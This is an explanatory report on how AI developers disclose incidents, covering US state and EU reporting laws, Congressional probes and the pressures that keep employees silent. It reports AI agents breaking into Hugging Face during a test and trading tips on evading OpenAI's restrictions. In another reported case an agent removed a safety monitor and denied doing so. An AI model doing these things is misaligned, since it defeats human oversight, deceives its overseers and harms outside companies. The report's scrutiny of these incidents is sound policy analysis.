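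OpenAI says it will "defer to" victims "on if and when to make the incident public". Mackenzie Arnold objected that other incident-reporting systems allow a delay of at most 90 days and almost never leave the decision to the victim. The blogger thezvi, who relayed the objection in *What Also Happened*, added that a company could keep a victim quiet through persuasion, payment or threats. There is no evidence that OpenAI has done any of these. A more ordinary problem is that a victim, such as a university that missed an intruder, may be as reluctant as OpenAI to disclose the incident, which then stays secret because both prefer it. A fixed delay, after which OpenAI publishes with or without the victim's name, would protect victims without giving them a veto.

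OpenAI could also answer much of the criticism about selection by publishing how many cases employees flag, how many the reviewers reject and why. It has warned that its published reports do not show how often misalignment occurs, but outsiders still cannot tell whether they are reading most of the cases or only a few.

### What Anthropic and Google promise

Under the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, Anthropic's main promise is to publish a report on the overall risks from its models every three to six months. A serious incident might well appear in such a report, but the reports are too infrequent to warn anyone the incident affected. Anthropic also chooses what to leave out, and METR has seen examples that were missing from the public version. Anthropic published its four reports of break-ins in July and September without a framework like OpenAI's.

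Google promised less. In the 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, it said it would aim to share information with government authorities if a model reached a dangerous level of capability and posed a material risk to public safety that Google had not dealt with. This promise was made to officials and depended more on what a model can do than on what it has done. Google's model entered three companies' systems during a faulty test, but it may not have come near that threshold. OpenAI's written commitments therefore offer the public more than those of either rival, although OpenAI also had the most to explain.

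### What companies told Congress

On 10 August, Greg Casar and dozens of other members of Congress wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic, asking how many similar incidents there had been and requesting logs. OpenAI replied that it was building automatic shutdown for its AI systems, monitoring their tool use more closely and making it harder for them to reach the internet during tests, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI developing automated shutdown capabilities for AI systems*. OpenAI sent no logs and mentioned earlier activity in May and June only in the footnote that Casar complained about.

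Anthropic did little better, and Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026) accused it of failing to fully answer most of the questions. Anthropic had not said how often in the past year a model used inside the company had acted outside its authorised container, or whether the company had told any government, victim or member of the public. Casar gave both companies until 15 September to reply again.

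A letter from an individual member of Congress has no legal force, so a company that refuses to answer one risks little more than a critical press release. Companies also have a fair reason not to publish logs, which can contain other companies' secrets and instructions that an attacker could copy, but this is a poor reason to withhold a number. OpenAI's six reports, published the day after Casar's deadline, did not include a number either.

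On 9 September Josh Hawley, a Republican senator who leads a subcommittee, opened an investigation into OpenAI. This is harder to ignore because Senate committees can issue subpoenas. Hawley accused OpenAI of having "redacted many important details" about the Hugging Face attack and asked it 16 questions, with documents due by 1 October, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. OpenAI's spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the company had investigated extensively and published a detailed report. That report covers the Hugging Face attack, but Hawley had also asked about "other incidents of AI models going rogue".

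## What the law requires companies to report

Several laws require companies to report certain incidents, whereas members of Congress cannot force a developer to answer their letters. Three US states and the European Union have created reporting duties specifically for AI developers. Older laws on personal data, listed companies and critical infrastructure can also apply to them. As of December 2026, some of these duties are not yet in force, and under most of them the public never sees the reports.

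| Law | In force | What triggers a report | Who receives it, and by when | Maximum penalty | Does the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Since 1 January 2026 | A "critical safety incident" | Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days | $1 million per violation | Only an anonymised yearly summary, from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | The same | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each repeat | Only an anonymised yearly summary, from 2028 |
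| Illinois, SB 315 | From 1 January 2027 | The same | The state emergency agency and attorney general, within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each repeat | Only an anonymised yearly summary, by 2029 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, and its code of practice | Since August 2025, with fines since August 2026 | A "serious incident" | The European AI Office, within 2 to 15 days under the code | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No |
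| EU data protection law (GDPR) | Since 2018 | A breach of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | The national data authority, within 72 hours | 2% of worldwide turnover or €10 million, whichever is higher | The people affected hear if the risk to them is high |
| US state data-breach laws (California's as the example) | Since 2003, with a 30-day limit since 2026 | Theft of certain unencrypted personal details | The people affected, within 30 days | Lawsuits for damages | Yes, for larger breaches |
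| SEC rule for listed companies | Since December 2023 | A "material" cyber incident | Investors, within four business days of the company judging it material | Set case by case | Yes |
| US critical-infrastructure act of 2022 | Only once a final rule takes effect | A substantial cyber incident | The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, within 72 hours | Subpoena and court order | No |

### The four limbs of a critical safety incident

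The state AI laws cover developers of "frontier models", meaning models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A model that reaches similar abilities with less computing falls outside them. California's definition of a reportable incident, in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), reappears almost word for word in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. An incident must fit at least one of four limbs:

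1. Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or copies them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. A catastrophic risk is one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident in which a model helps to make a weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or evades control.
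3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The first limb leaves out almost any realistic theft of model weights. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model, the developer would not have to report the theft until someone was hurt. The injury might happen a year later in another country, and the developer might never learn that its model had contributed.

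New York's legislature first passed a broader version of the RAISE Act. As National Law Review summarised it, developers had to report theft of weights, or a model acting on its own without a user's request, when the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the narrower final text on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, which said the change brought the act closer to California's.

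Only the fourth limb can apply before anybody is harmed. Arnold and Llerena, of the Institute for Law and AI, applied it to the July breach of Hugging Face and found every part of it open to dispute. The agents may have deceived OpenAI by getting round its restrictions, or they may simply have used every available means to solve the task. The condition about tests was arguably met, because OpenAI had designed the exercise to measure hacking skill, not to provoke an attack on a real company. Arnold and Llerena thought the last condition was the hardest to satisfy, because the attack injured nobody and cost little money, which is far short of 50 deaths.

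The three conditions are even harder to meet together. A developer is most likely to catch and prove deception in tests designed to look for it, which the provision excludes. Outside those tests, the evidence is usually ambiguous. Suppose a company's lawyer thinks each condition has an independent 70% chance of being met. The chance that all three are met is then about 34%, so the lawyer can honestly advise that no report is due. Arnold and Llerena object that a company often cannot tell whether a model was deceptive, or whether the risk has risen, without the kind of inquiry that a report is supposed to start.

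The disguised commands that Wijk and colleagues later found make the deception condition easier to meet than it looked in July. But the best fit for the fourth limb may be the episode of 6 October, when an OpenAI agent doing ordinary work removed a safety monitor from some software and denied it when asked. The episode involved both deception and disabled monitoring, but it remains unclear whether it showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe, and OpenAI did not give it the company's highest severity rating. If OpenAI reported it to California, the report is confidential.

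### How the state duties work in practice

The developer decides whether an incident qualifies. OpenAI describes its process in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it publishes to comply with California's law and the EU code. Staff first assess whether an event is a safety incident under an internal plan, which uses broader definitions than the law. They then analyse whether any law requires an outside report. The framework lists ways the company may learn of an incident, including automated monitoring, employees and "notification from regulators or the press".

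California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after they discover it. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours, starting when they know enough to form a reasonable belief that one has occurred, which leaves less room for a long investigation before the deadline starts running. All three states shorten the limit to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report can be brief. California asks for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. If a developer's agents break into someone else's system, none of the three laws requires the developer to warn the owner.

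The penalties are small for companies of this size. In the invented example used earlier, staying silent was the better financial choice whenever the chance of exposure was below 25%. A $1 million fine would lower that threshold to about 24.9%. The penalties also apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A smaller frontier developer has the same duty to report but faces no fine under these laws for ignoring it.

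Other parts of the laws can apply to a developer even if it has no incident to report. California can fine a large developer for breaking its own published safety framework, or for making a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Illinois will be the first state to require a yearly independent audit, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The auditors will check whether a developer follows its framework, including the part on identifying and responding to incidents, but their remit does not expressly include the separate section on reporting incidents.

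California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) already accepts reports from companies and the public through a confidential portal, according to its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*. The state exempted the reports from its public records law because the legislature considered that releasing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Officials may pass reports to the governor, the legislature or the federal government. CalMatters (2025) judged that these measures "stop short of full public visibility". The first yearly anonymised summary is due on 1 January 2027. Few companies train models large enough to be covered by the law, so even an anonymised summary may be revealing, but a total of zero could mean that nothing serious happened or that the law's definition of an incident excluded what did.

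### The EU AI Act and the report on the German wiki

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the act describes as posing systemic risk, to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights.

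The precise deadlines come from a voluntary code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, and Meta has refused. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. The code lists the copying of model weights, including by the model itself, as an example of a serious cybersecurity breach, so it is much clearer about weight theft than any of the US state laws.

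Lawyers could still argue over whether the code goes beyond the act. The act's list of harms does not mention cybersecurity breaches, so a company might say that a theft with no further consequences is not yet a serious incident. The act also excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, which could matter a great deal for incidents involving agents, because most of the known ones happened during training or tests. But signatories to the code have promised to track serious incidents throughout a model's life, and the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. A regulator could argue that agents writing on other people's websites were operating in those conditions.

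As Nolan reported, the European Commission has confirmed receiving OpenAI's report on the German wiki but has not confirmed when it arrived. The date also matters for judging whether OpenAI met any legal deadline. If OpenAI became aware of the episode on 21 June, when visitors from its network looked at the wiki, and if it was a serious incident with a 15-day limit, the report was due by 6 July. Neither condition is certain. A company may also report an event that it does not think it has to report, so the report does not show that OpenAI accepted a legal duty.

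A company could tell a European regulator about an incident that no US law clearly required it to report. Alex Bores, a New York legislator who has campaigned for AI regulation, asked whether OpenAI had stonewalled Congress while answering the EU. That depends partly on when OpenAI answered the EU, because it sent its incomplete reply to Congress on 31 August. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover events like these.

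Unlike the state fines, EU fines could change a company's decision about whether to report an incident. For a developer with $30 billion in yearly turnover, a 3% fine would be $900 million. If that were added to the damage from exposure in the earlier example, staying silent would cost less than reporting only if the chance of exposure was below about 8%. But the fines give the company no new reason to tell anyone except the AI Office, which must keep the report confidential. The Commission could not impose these fines until 2 August 2026, after both the wiki episode and the Hugging Face breach.

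### Duties that apply to other businesses too

Data-breach laws require whoever held the personal data to report the breach. After the Hugging Face attack, any such duty fell mainly on Hugging Face, because the intruders had entered its systems. OpenAI would have to notify people about data that it held itself. The clearest example is the ChatGPT users' images that its agents posted online, because European law treats a photograph of an identifiable person as personal data. OpenAI has not said whether any of the images showed an identifiable person.

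American breach laws are narrower. California's covers a name combined with details such as a social security or bank account number, or a username with its password. A stolen conversation about someone's marriage might contain none of these. Model weights, source code and research notes are not personal data in either system, so a thief could take a developer's most valuable secrets without the developer having to report it under these laws.

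The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock-market regulator, requires listed companies to publicly describe a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably think it important. The company makes that judgement itself but must not delay it unreasonably. The US attorney general can postpone publication for reasons of national security or public safety. The rule applies to Google's parent company and Meta, but not to OpenAI or Anthropic, whose shares are not listed.

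Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act in 2022, but companies have no duty under it until CISA issues a final rule. The agency published a proposed rule in 2024 and missed its October 2025 deadline for the final one. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) noted that there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident. The proposed rule would cover many companies that supply software and IT services to the federal government, probably including the leading AI developers. It would require them to report a substantial loss of confidential information, which would probably include the theft of model weights.

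### Four events put to the test

The table shows how each law would apply to the developer if every duty were already in force, using CISA's proposed version of the critical-infrastructure rule. "Arguable" marks points on which lawyers could reasonably disagree.

| Event | State AI laws | EU AI Act and code | Personal-data laws | SEC rule | Critical-infrastructure rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
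| Intrusion into OpenAI's forum, 2023 | No. The hacker did not reach the weights and nobody was hurt | Arguable. It was a breach, but perhaps not a serious one | Arguable. Only if the messages held personal data that put people at risk | No, because OpenAI is unlisted. If it were listed, arguable | Arguable. It depends on how much was taken |
| Hugging Face breach, 2026 | Arguable, but probably not | Arguable. A serious cyberattack, but during a test | Not for OpenAI. Hugging Face may have had a duty | No, because OpenAI is unlisted | Arguable. Hugging Face is the likelier reporter |
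| German wiki, 2026 | Almost certainly not | Arguable. The Commission has a report | No | No | No |
| Hypothetical theft of weights by an outsider, with no personal data | No, unless death or injury follows | Yes for signatories to the code, within five days. Arguable for others | No | Yes for a listed company, if material. No for OpenAI or Anthropic | Probably yes |

Most of these laws did not exist in 2023, when OpenAI's executives decided to keep the forum intrusion private. Only the breach laws in the table could have applied, and the executives said that no customer data had been taken, which would largely rule out a duty to report under those laws. Companies in the US also generally have no legal duty to report thefts from them to the police, and Google referred Linwei Ding to the FBI voluntarily.

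The wiki incident fails the state test because it wasn't dangerous enough. The agents did trade tips on getting around OpenAI's restrictions, which might count as deception, but it is hard to see how spam on an old programming site demonstrates a higher risk of mass death. The Hugging Face attack comes closer to meeting the test, since a model that can break into a company unaided might one day break into a power station. A cautious lawyer could advise reporting it on that ground, because there is no penalty for an unnecessary report.

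Until the critical-infrastructure rule takes effect, a privately held American developer whose model weights were stolen would have a clear duty to report the theft only in Europe. It would have to tell EU officials within five days, but it could lawfully say nothing to the US government, the state of California or the public. Arnold and Llerena note that the AI Act allows the European Commission to share such information with other governments under confidentiality agreements. Without such an agreement, European officials could know of the theft of a leading American model before the US government did.

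### What a stock-market listing changes

OpenAI and Anthropic would have to follow the SEC rule once they sold shares to the public. They would then probably have to disclose a theft of weights publicly, unless they could argue that investors would not care. The rule covers incidents that endanger a company's own systems or the information in them, so it may not cover some harm by a developer's own agents, such as an attack on a stranger's website from a secure laboratory. The July attack would have fit the rule better, because the agents also took control of part of OpenAI's research systems.

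The duty to be honest with investors starts earlier, when a company sells shares. Its prospectus must describe the main risks, and buyers can sue if it leaves out something important or presents a danger as merely possible after it has already happened. In March 2018, Google found a flaw that had exposed private details from its social network, Google+, but did not disclose it, partly because it feared attracting regulators' attention. The Wall Street Journal revealed the flaw that October. Investors sued Google's parent, Alphabet, because its filings in the meantime had reported no significant change in its risks, and the company settled for $350 million in 2024.

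An AI developer with an old incident is in a similar position. It could have to disclose an intrusion in its prospectus if the intrusion would matter to a buyer, even if no safety law requires reporting it. But the test is whether the incident matters financially to investors, so one that endangered the public without threatening the company's value might not have to be disclosed. A listed company with hundreds of billions of dollars in sales can also absorb losses that would be material to a smaller one.

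### Pending bills, and how wide the trigger should be

The most developed federal proposal would drop the harm requirement for two of the four categories of incident. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July, would give developers 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department about any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights or any loss of control of a model. Fines could reach $1 million for each day a violation continued, and would also apply to smaller frontier developers. The reports would remain confidential, but state attorneys general could request them.

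The hypothetical theft of weights would be reportable under this bill, and the Hugging Face breach probably would be. The wiki case is less clear, because the bill does not define "loss of control". *Congress moves at tech pace*, a blog post whose writer is not a lawyer, reads the phrase as covering any model that breaks out of its testing sandbox. A developer's lawyer would probably argue that a model the developer could switch off at any moment was never out of control. The Institute for Security and Technology concluded from the critical-infrastructure act that whether a law can be enforced depends on how it defines terms like these.

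In September, Jay Obernolte, the Republican congressman who introduced the bill, hoped for a committee hearing in November and a full House vote in December, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The office of his Democratic partner, Lori Trahan, said then that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be federalised. Trahan has since revised the bill. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), neither the revised bill nor the two other major federal proposals would override stronger state laws, and none had become law by 4 December.

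A state could also act without Congress. New York's new office may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that serve safety and transparency. It could ask for more detail after an incident, though a developer might challenge a rule that covered incidents outside the statutory definition. California's law gives the state less room to change its reporting requirements. It requires an annual review of the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but not of the definition of a critical safety incident.

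Supporters of a narrow trigger worry that a broad one would send regulators too many minor reports. Test results give this some support. In the UK AI Security Institute's July tests, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, according to Lemieux and Abouzeid. Those tests deliberately gave the agents internet access, so the rate will not hold everywhere, but a developer with millions of runs could have an enormous number of reports to file if every such action counted. Each report would also take time from the engineers trying to contain the problem.

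Confidentiality is a stronger objection to a broad reporting duty than cost. A file describing how AI agents escaped from several laboratories would help an attacker, and a state emergency office may be easier to break into than the companies that sent the reports. If companies must report only the escapes they discover, a broad duty can also discourage them from monitoring, because monitoring less leaves them with less to report.

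Arnold and Llerena answer most of these points by separating what a company must report from how quickly and in how much detail. They would require rapid notice only for the most severe events and let companies report the rest periodically, sometimes in anonymous or combined form. To stop companies from avoiding reports by not looking for problems, they would set minimum standards for risk assessments. Their main argument for broad reporting is that the government would learn little new from a law that required reports only after mass casualties. They would make model theft, loss of control, and unexpected events that reveal dangerous abilities or security failures reportable even when no harm results.

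Over-reporting is a smaller risk with AI developers than in other industries. CISA estimated that its critical-infrastructure rule would cover about 316,000 organisations and bring in some 210,000 reports by 2033. Only a few companies train frontier models, and a regulator with a modest staff could read several hundred short reports a year from them. Leaks of the reports are a harder problem. A first notice that gave only the date, the type of incident and whether outsiders were affected would be of little use to a thief but would still alert the government to the incident.

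## What keeps employees silent

When no law requires a company to report an incident, the public may hear of it only if an employee talks. Some rules forbid employees to describe an incident, and breaking them can lead to a lawsuit or, in rare cases, prison. Even when no rule forbids it, an employee who speaks could lose a job, a visa or several million dollars in shares.

### What an employee may not say

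The broadest restraint is the non-disclosure agreement, a contract in which an employee promises to keep company information confidential. Staff usually sign one when they join, and it normally still binds them after they leave. It tends to cover anything the company has not published, including security incidents in which nobody took valuable technology. Breaking the agreement is not a crime, but the company can sue for damages or ask a court to order the person to stop talking. It rarely needs to do so with a current employee, because it can dismiss them.

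Trade-secret law applies even to people who have not signed a confidentiality agreement. A trade secret is business information that is valuable because competitors do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, the owner can sue for its losses, and a court can add up to twice that amount if the defendant acted wilfully and maliciously. Trade-secret theft is also a crime punishable by up to 10 years in prison, or 15 if the thief intended to benefit a foreign government.

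Prosecutors must also show that the defendant meant to benefit someone other than the trade secret's owner economically. That would be hard to prove against an employee who told a reporter about a break-in and gained nothing from it. A civil suit is a more realistic threat. The act protects whistleblowers who disclose trade secrets in confidence to a lawyer or a government official, but Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025) note in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* that disclosing trade secrets to the press or the public remains illegal.

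Lawyer-client privilege lets a company keep its communications with its lawyers out of court. If lawyers run the inquiry into an incident, the privilege can cover their interviews with staff. It belongs to the company, so an employee cannot waive it. The privilege does not cover the underlying facts, such as an alert that an engineer saw. But the engineer may have no document to prove them, since lawyers sometimes ask investigators not to write a report. According to *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), a review by the nonprofit AI Whistleblower Initiative, OpenAI's whistleblowing policy does not promise that the company won't claim privilege over discussions of an employee's own report. Such a claim could weaken the employee's case if OpenAI later punished them for reporting.

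A criminal investigation gives employees another, temporary reason to stay silent. Public talk about the recorder in OpenAI's conference room, for example, could have warned the suspect. US law generally lets an ordinary witness talk about an investigation, but deliberately tipping off a suspect can be obstruction of justice, and a company can tell its staff to say nothing. This restraint is the easiest to defend because the reason for it ends once the police make an arrest. If they never find a suspect, though, it may not occur to anyone to tell the staff that they can talk.

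Some employees also work on government contracts. In 2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. People with a security clearance make a lifelong promise to the government to protect classified information, and revealing it can lead to a long prison sentence. The government can classify only information it owns, produces or controls, so information about a break-in at a developer isn't classified merely because it is dangerous, but it might be if the intruder reached a system the company runs for a military customer. Defence contracts also commonly forbid contractors to release unclassified information about the work without approval.

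### Why security incidents are harder to describe than other complaints

An employee can fully describe harassment or unpaid wages without explaining how the company's products work. To describe a break-in fully, an employee may have to say what the intruder took, which can reveal a trade secret, and how they got in, which can show other attackers a flaw that the company hasn't fixed. This gives the company a stronger case in court and gives conscientious employees a good reason to hesitate.

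But much of the important information about an incident carries neither danger. The table gives the likely position for five things an employee might reveal.

| What the employee reveals | Covered by a non-disclosure agreement? | A trade secret? | Useful to an attacker or competitor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder read the staff chat system | Yes | Probably not | Hardly |
| What the intruder learned about a model's design | Yes | Yes | Yes |
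| Agents escaped from a test | Yes | Probably not | Hardly |
| The unfixed flaw they escaped through | Yes | Arguable | Yes |
| Staff had seen warnings and let the test continue | Yes | Probably not | Hardly |

Wilson and colleagues make a similar distinction. They argue that a company's method for testing safety might be a trade secret, while the finding that a model poses a substantial risk might not be. Only two of the five disclosures in the table would give away a secret or help an attacker, but a typical non-disclosure agreement covers all five. The fact that an incident happened therefore stays hidden mainly because of the contract, although the case for keeping that fact secret is the weakest.

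### OpenAI's exit papers in 2024

A non-disparagement agreement goes further than a non-disclosure agreement because it can forbid criticism based entirely on public facts. Meta has enforced such a restriction against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director who wrote a book criticizing the company. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that Meta used an arbitration clause in her contract to bar her from promoting the book. At a London event in 2025, she mimed sealing her lips and let her fellow speaker answer whenever the conversation came near Facebook.

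Until May 2024, OpenAI put many more people under similar pressure. It paid staff partly in equity, which they earned over several years. Employees normally keep equity they have already earned, known as vested equity, but OpenAI told departing employees in their exit papers that they could lose it unless they signed a release within 60 days. The release included a lifelong promise not to criticise the company and a ban on mentioning that the promise existed.

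Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI that spring, refused to sign the exit papers. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that he stood to lose nearly $2 million. The news site Vox described the papers on 17 May. Sam Altman replied that the company had never taken back anybody's vested equity and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the clause. Within a week, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity and released them from the promise, except where it bound both sides.

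Altman's point that OpenAI had never carried out the threat is a weak defense, because someone deciding whether to sign could not know that. The secrecy clause also made it harder to ask people who had left earlier.

The exit agreements may also have helped to keep the 2023 forum intrusion from becoming public. OpenAI told its staff about the intrusion in April 2023, and for the next 13 months anyone who left had reason to fear losing equity if they criticised the company. The New York Times published the story six weeks after OpenAI dropped those terms. The timing is only weak evidence that the agreements had kept people silent, because the sources were anonymous and the duty of confidentiality had not changed. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had warned the board about security, had already alluded to the breach on a podcast in June 2024.

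On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous. They wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". They asked AI companies to make four commitments:

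1. Not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and not to punish such criticism by withholding vested equity.
2. To give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to raise such concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. To support open criticism, including in public, as long as employees protect trade secrets.
4. Not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

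The fourth commitment is the most contentious because the employee would decide when the other channels had failed. The signatories accepted that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily, and that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process if one exists. Wilson and colleagues support stronger protection for AI staff but would still prohibit them from publicly disclosing trade secrets.

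The following month, OpenAI employees complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that their agreements required them to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. OpenAI said it had never tried to stop staff from talking to regulators, and published its whistleblowing policy that October.

OpenAI's 2024 retreat from non-disparagement agreements seems to have made a difference. Three safety researchers it dismissed in 2026 criticised the company by name within about a week. But they wrote about their dismissals and safety policy, not about any undisclosed incident, which their confidentiality agreements would probably still cover.

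### Dismissal

Most American employees work "at will", which means the company can dismiss them at any time for any reason the law does not forbid. According to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), Aschenbrenner says that OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing him in spring 2024 was that he had leaked other information, but that the real motive was political. On the June podcast, he said the "leak" was a brainstorming document on future safety and security measures, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing what he considered sensitive. He also said OpenAI had told him that it dismissed him instead of giving him a warning because of his security memo. OpenAI denies any connection between the memo and his dismissal.

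The dismissals around the start of October 2026 followed a similar pattern. Tomek Korbak, METR's contact at OpenAI, wrote that a guard took his badge and walked him out, and that the company gave him nothing in writing. Mikita Balesni, who also worked on the Hugging Face investigation, said OpenAI had told him he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Jasmine Wang said the company dismissed her for opening an executive's email. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that she had once needed access to that inbox for her work and had been unable to get that access removed. Wang also said she had reported the mistake within minutes, according to Koch's *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026).

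OpenAI gives a very different account. It told NPR, in a story carried by KJZZ, that all three researchers had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. In a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said that a thorough investigation had found the violations, that it forgives good-faith mistakes, and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It did not publish the evidence, because it generally keeps employment matters private.

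Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, and the accounts may overlap. Raising a security concern usually means handling sensitive information, and working with outside reviewers means sharing some of it. A company that wants to remove someone who has done either can probably find a rule they have broken, but an employee who really has been careless can also usually point to a concern they once raised.

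The remaining staff have to guess what is allowed. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that the three researchers wrote to OpenAI's safety leadership that the company's communications about the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid. OpenAI could reduce that fear by telling the three in writing exactly what they did wrong, without publishing anything.

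The same difficulty arises in disputes unrelated to security. Early in 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*.

### Money, visas and a small field

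Even after OpenAI's retreat, employees who lose their jobs also lose any unvested equity. Someone with a $4 million grant that vests evenly over four years would lose $2 million if the company dismissed them after two. Employees who hold shares also have the same financial reason as the company to keep quiet, because bad news can lower the share price. Share prices fell by an average of 3.6% after outsiders revealed a cyber-attack that a company had withheld, and a fall of that size would cost an employee with $5 million in shares $180,000. OpenAI and Anthropic staff who expect a stock-market listing have an even stronger reason to avoid causing bad news just before it.

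A foreign employee may also lose the right to live in the United States. Someone on an H-1B visa, the usual permit for skilled foreign workers, generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave. That is a short time for a known leaker to find a new job. The number of people who keep quiet for this reason is hard to measure, because the same risk discourages them from explaining their silence.

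Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and many of their researchers know one another, so other employers would hear about an employee who leaked information. Public criticism may do less harm to a career. Jan Leike, who led a safety team at OpenAI, publicly accused the company in May 2024 of putting products ahead of safety, and Anthropic hired him the same month. But Leike had revealed no confidential information, and a rival may be less willing to hire someone who had.

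Some people stay silent out of loyalty, or because they think they can do more good inside the company. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) describes a report for the US State Department by Gladstone AI, which spoke to more than 200 experts, including staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. Many of those who privately shared worries expected to lose influence over later decisions if they went public. This is reasonable, since an engineer who keeps the job can argue for better monitoring before the next test. But the same reasoning applies after every incident, so it can justify silence indefinitely.

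### Knowing only part of the story

In July 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for slower development. This was fairly safe because there were so many of them and they were stating an opinion. But perhaps only a dozen people know the details of an undisclosed incident. If one of them talks to a reporter, the company has a dozen suspects and can check who opened the relevant files.

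OpenAI has restricted access to sensitive work, according to a Reuters investigation republished by NDTV. Employees had asked for tighter controls, which make theft harder. But these controls also mean that fewer people can notice when something is wrong, and each of them knows less. An engineer who sees one strange alert may reasonably assume that someone senior can explain it.

Wilson and colleagues describe the same problem at the aircraft maker Boeing, where ten more employees came forward with safety concerns after the whistleblower Joshua Dean died. Each had seen hazards, but because they did not know about one another, none could give a full account of the company's failings.

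People who come forward now tend to do so anonymously, as did those who told Reuters about the German wiki. AIWI has documented six people at frontier AI and big technology companies who spoke under their own names. It also found 16 anonymous cases in a single year, all reported through journalists. Fear could explain this pattern, but so could the growing number of reporters who cover AI companies.

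### What surveys of AI staff have found

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a Movchan Agency survey in which 82% of AI workers said they had stayed quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because speaking felt professionally risky, and 54% said this had happened more than once. The 82% figure is the most striking available, but also one of the weakest. Among the reasons for staying quiet, 42% named fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% named fear of losing equity or vesting.

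The survey gives some idea of why people hold back, but it doesn't show that 82% of staff would conceal a break-in. Its "AI workers" could include people who have never worked at a frontier developer. The question also treats silence about an exaggerated sales claim the same as silence about a dangerous model. Keeping quiet in one meeting in a whole career would be enough for a yes.

The wider American workforce gives a rough comparison. Outten & Golden's *National Survey Signals Workplace Ethics Are Near an Inflection Point* (2026) reports that one-third of the more than 1,000 Americans surveyed said fear of negative consequences would stop them from reporting misconduct. The two surveys cannot show that AI staff are more fearful than other workers, because one covered what people had done and the other what they would do. Outten & Golden, which commissioned the second survey, represents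 employees in disputes with their employers.

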